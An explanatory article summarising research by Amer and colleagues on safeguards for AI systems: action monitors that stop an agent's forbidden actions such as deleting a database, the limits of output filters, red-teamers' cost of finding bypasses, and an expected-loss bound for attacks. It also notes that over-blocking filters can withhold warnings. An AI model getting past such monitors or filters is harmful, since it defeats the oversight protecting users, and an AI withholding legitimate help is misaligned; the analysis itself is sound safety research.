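Amer and colleagues describe a safeguard for AI agents that can be perfect. If a developer can list the forbidden actions, and a monitor checks every action and can stop it in time, the monitor can block all the forbidden actions and no others. For example, it might stop an agent from deleting a database without having to predict what the agent's code will do. This doesn't help against dangerous advice, because delivering the text is itself the harmful action, so the monitor would first have to determine whether the text is dangerous.

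### A limit on perfection is not a price

None of the proofs establishes how hard a bypass is to find. Even if no filter is perfect, finding a bypass could take ten minutes or a thousand hours. Developers can only learn which by testing, so the hours and dollars that red-teamers report are more useful to them than the theorems.

A low average error rate isn't enough either, because attackers choose their requests. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

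expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an answer does. If 1 use in 100,000 is an attack and 1 attack in 100 succeeds, then 1 use in 10 million is a successful attack, even if the filter makes almost no mistakes with everyone else. Better classifiers reduce σ, and identity checks can reduce α.

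Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules set a tolerated error rate for a specified use and type of attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce something. US officials reportedly made such an absolute demand in June, when they set the condition for Fable 5 that Anthropic stop every bypass. The researchers add that regulators should also count the harm done by blocking, since a filter that withholds a warning or a repair can make people less safe.
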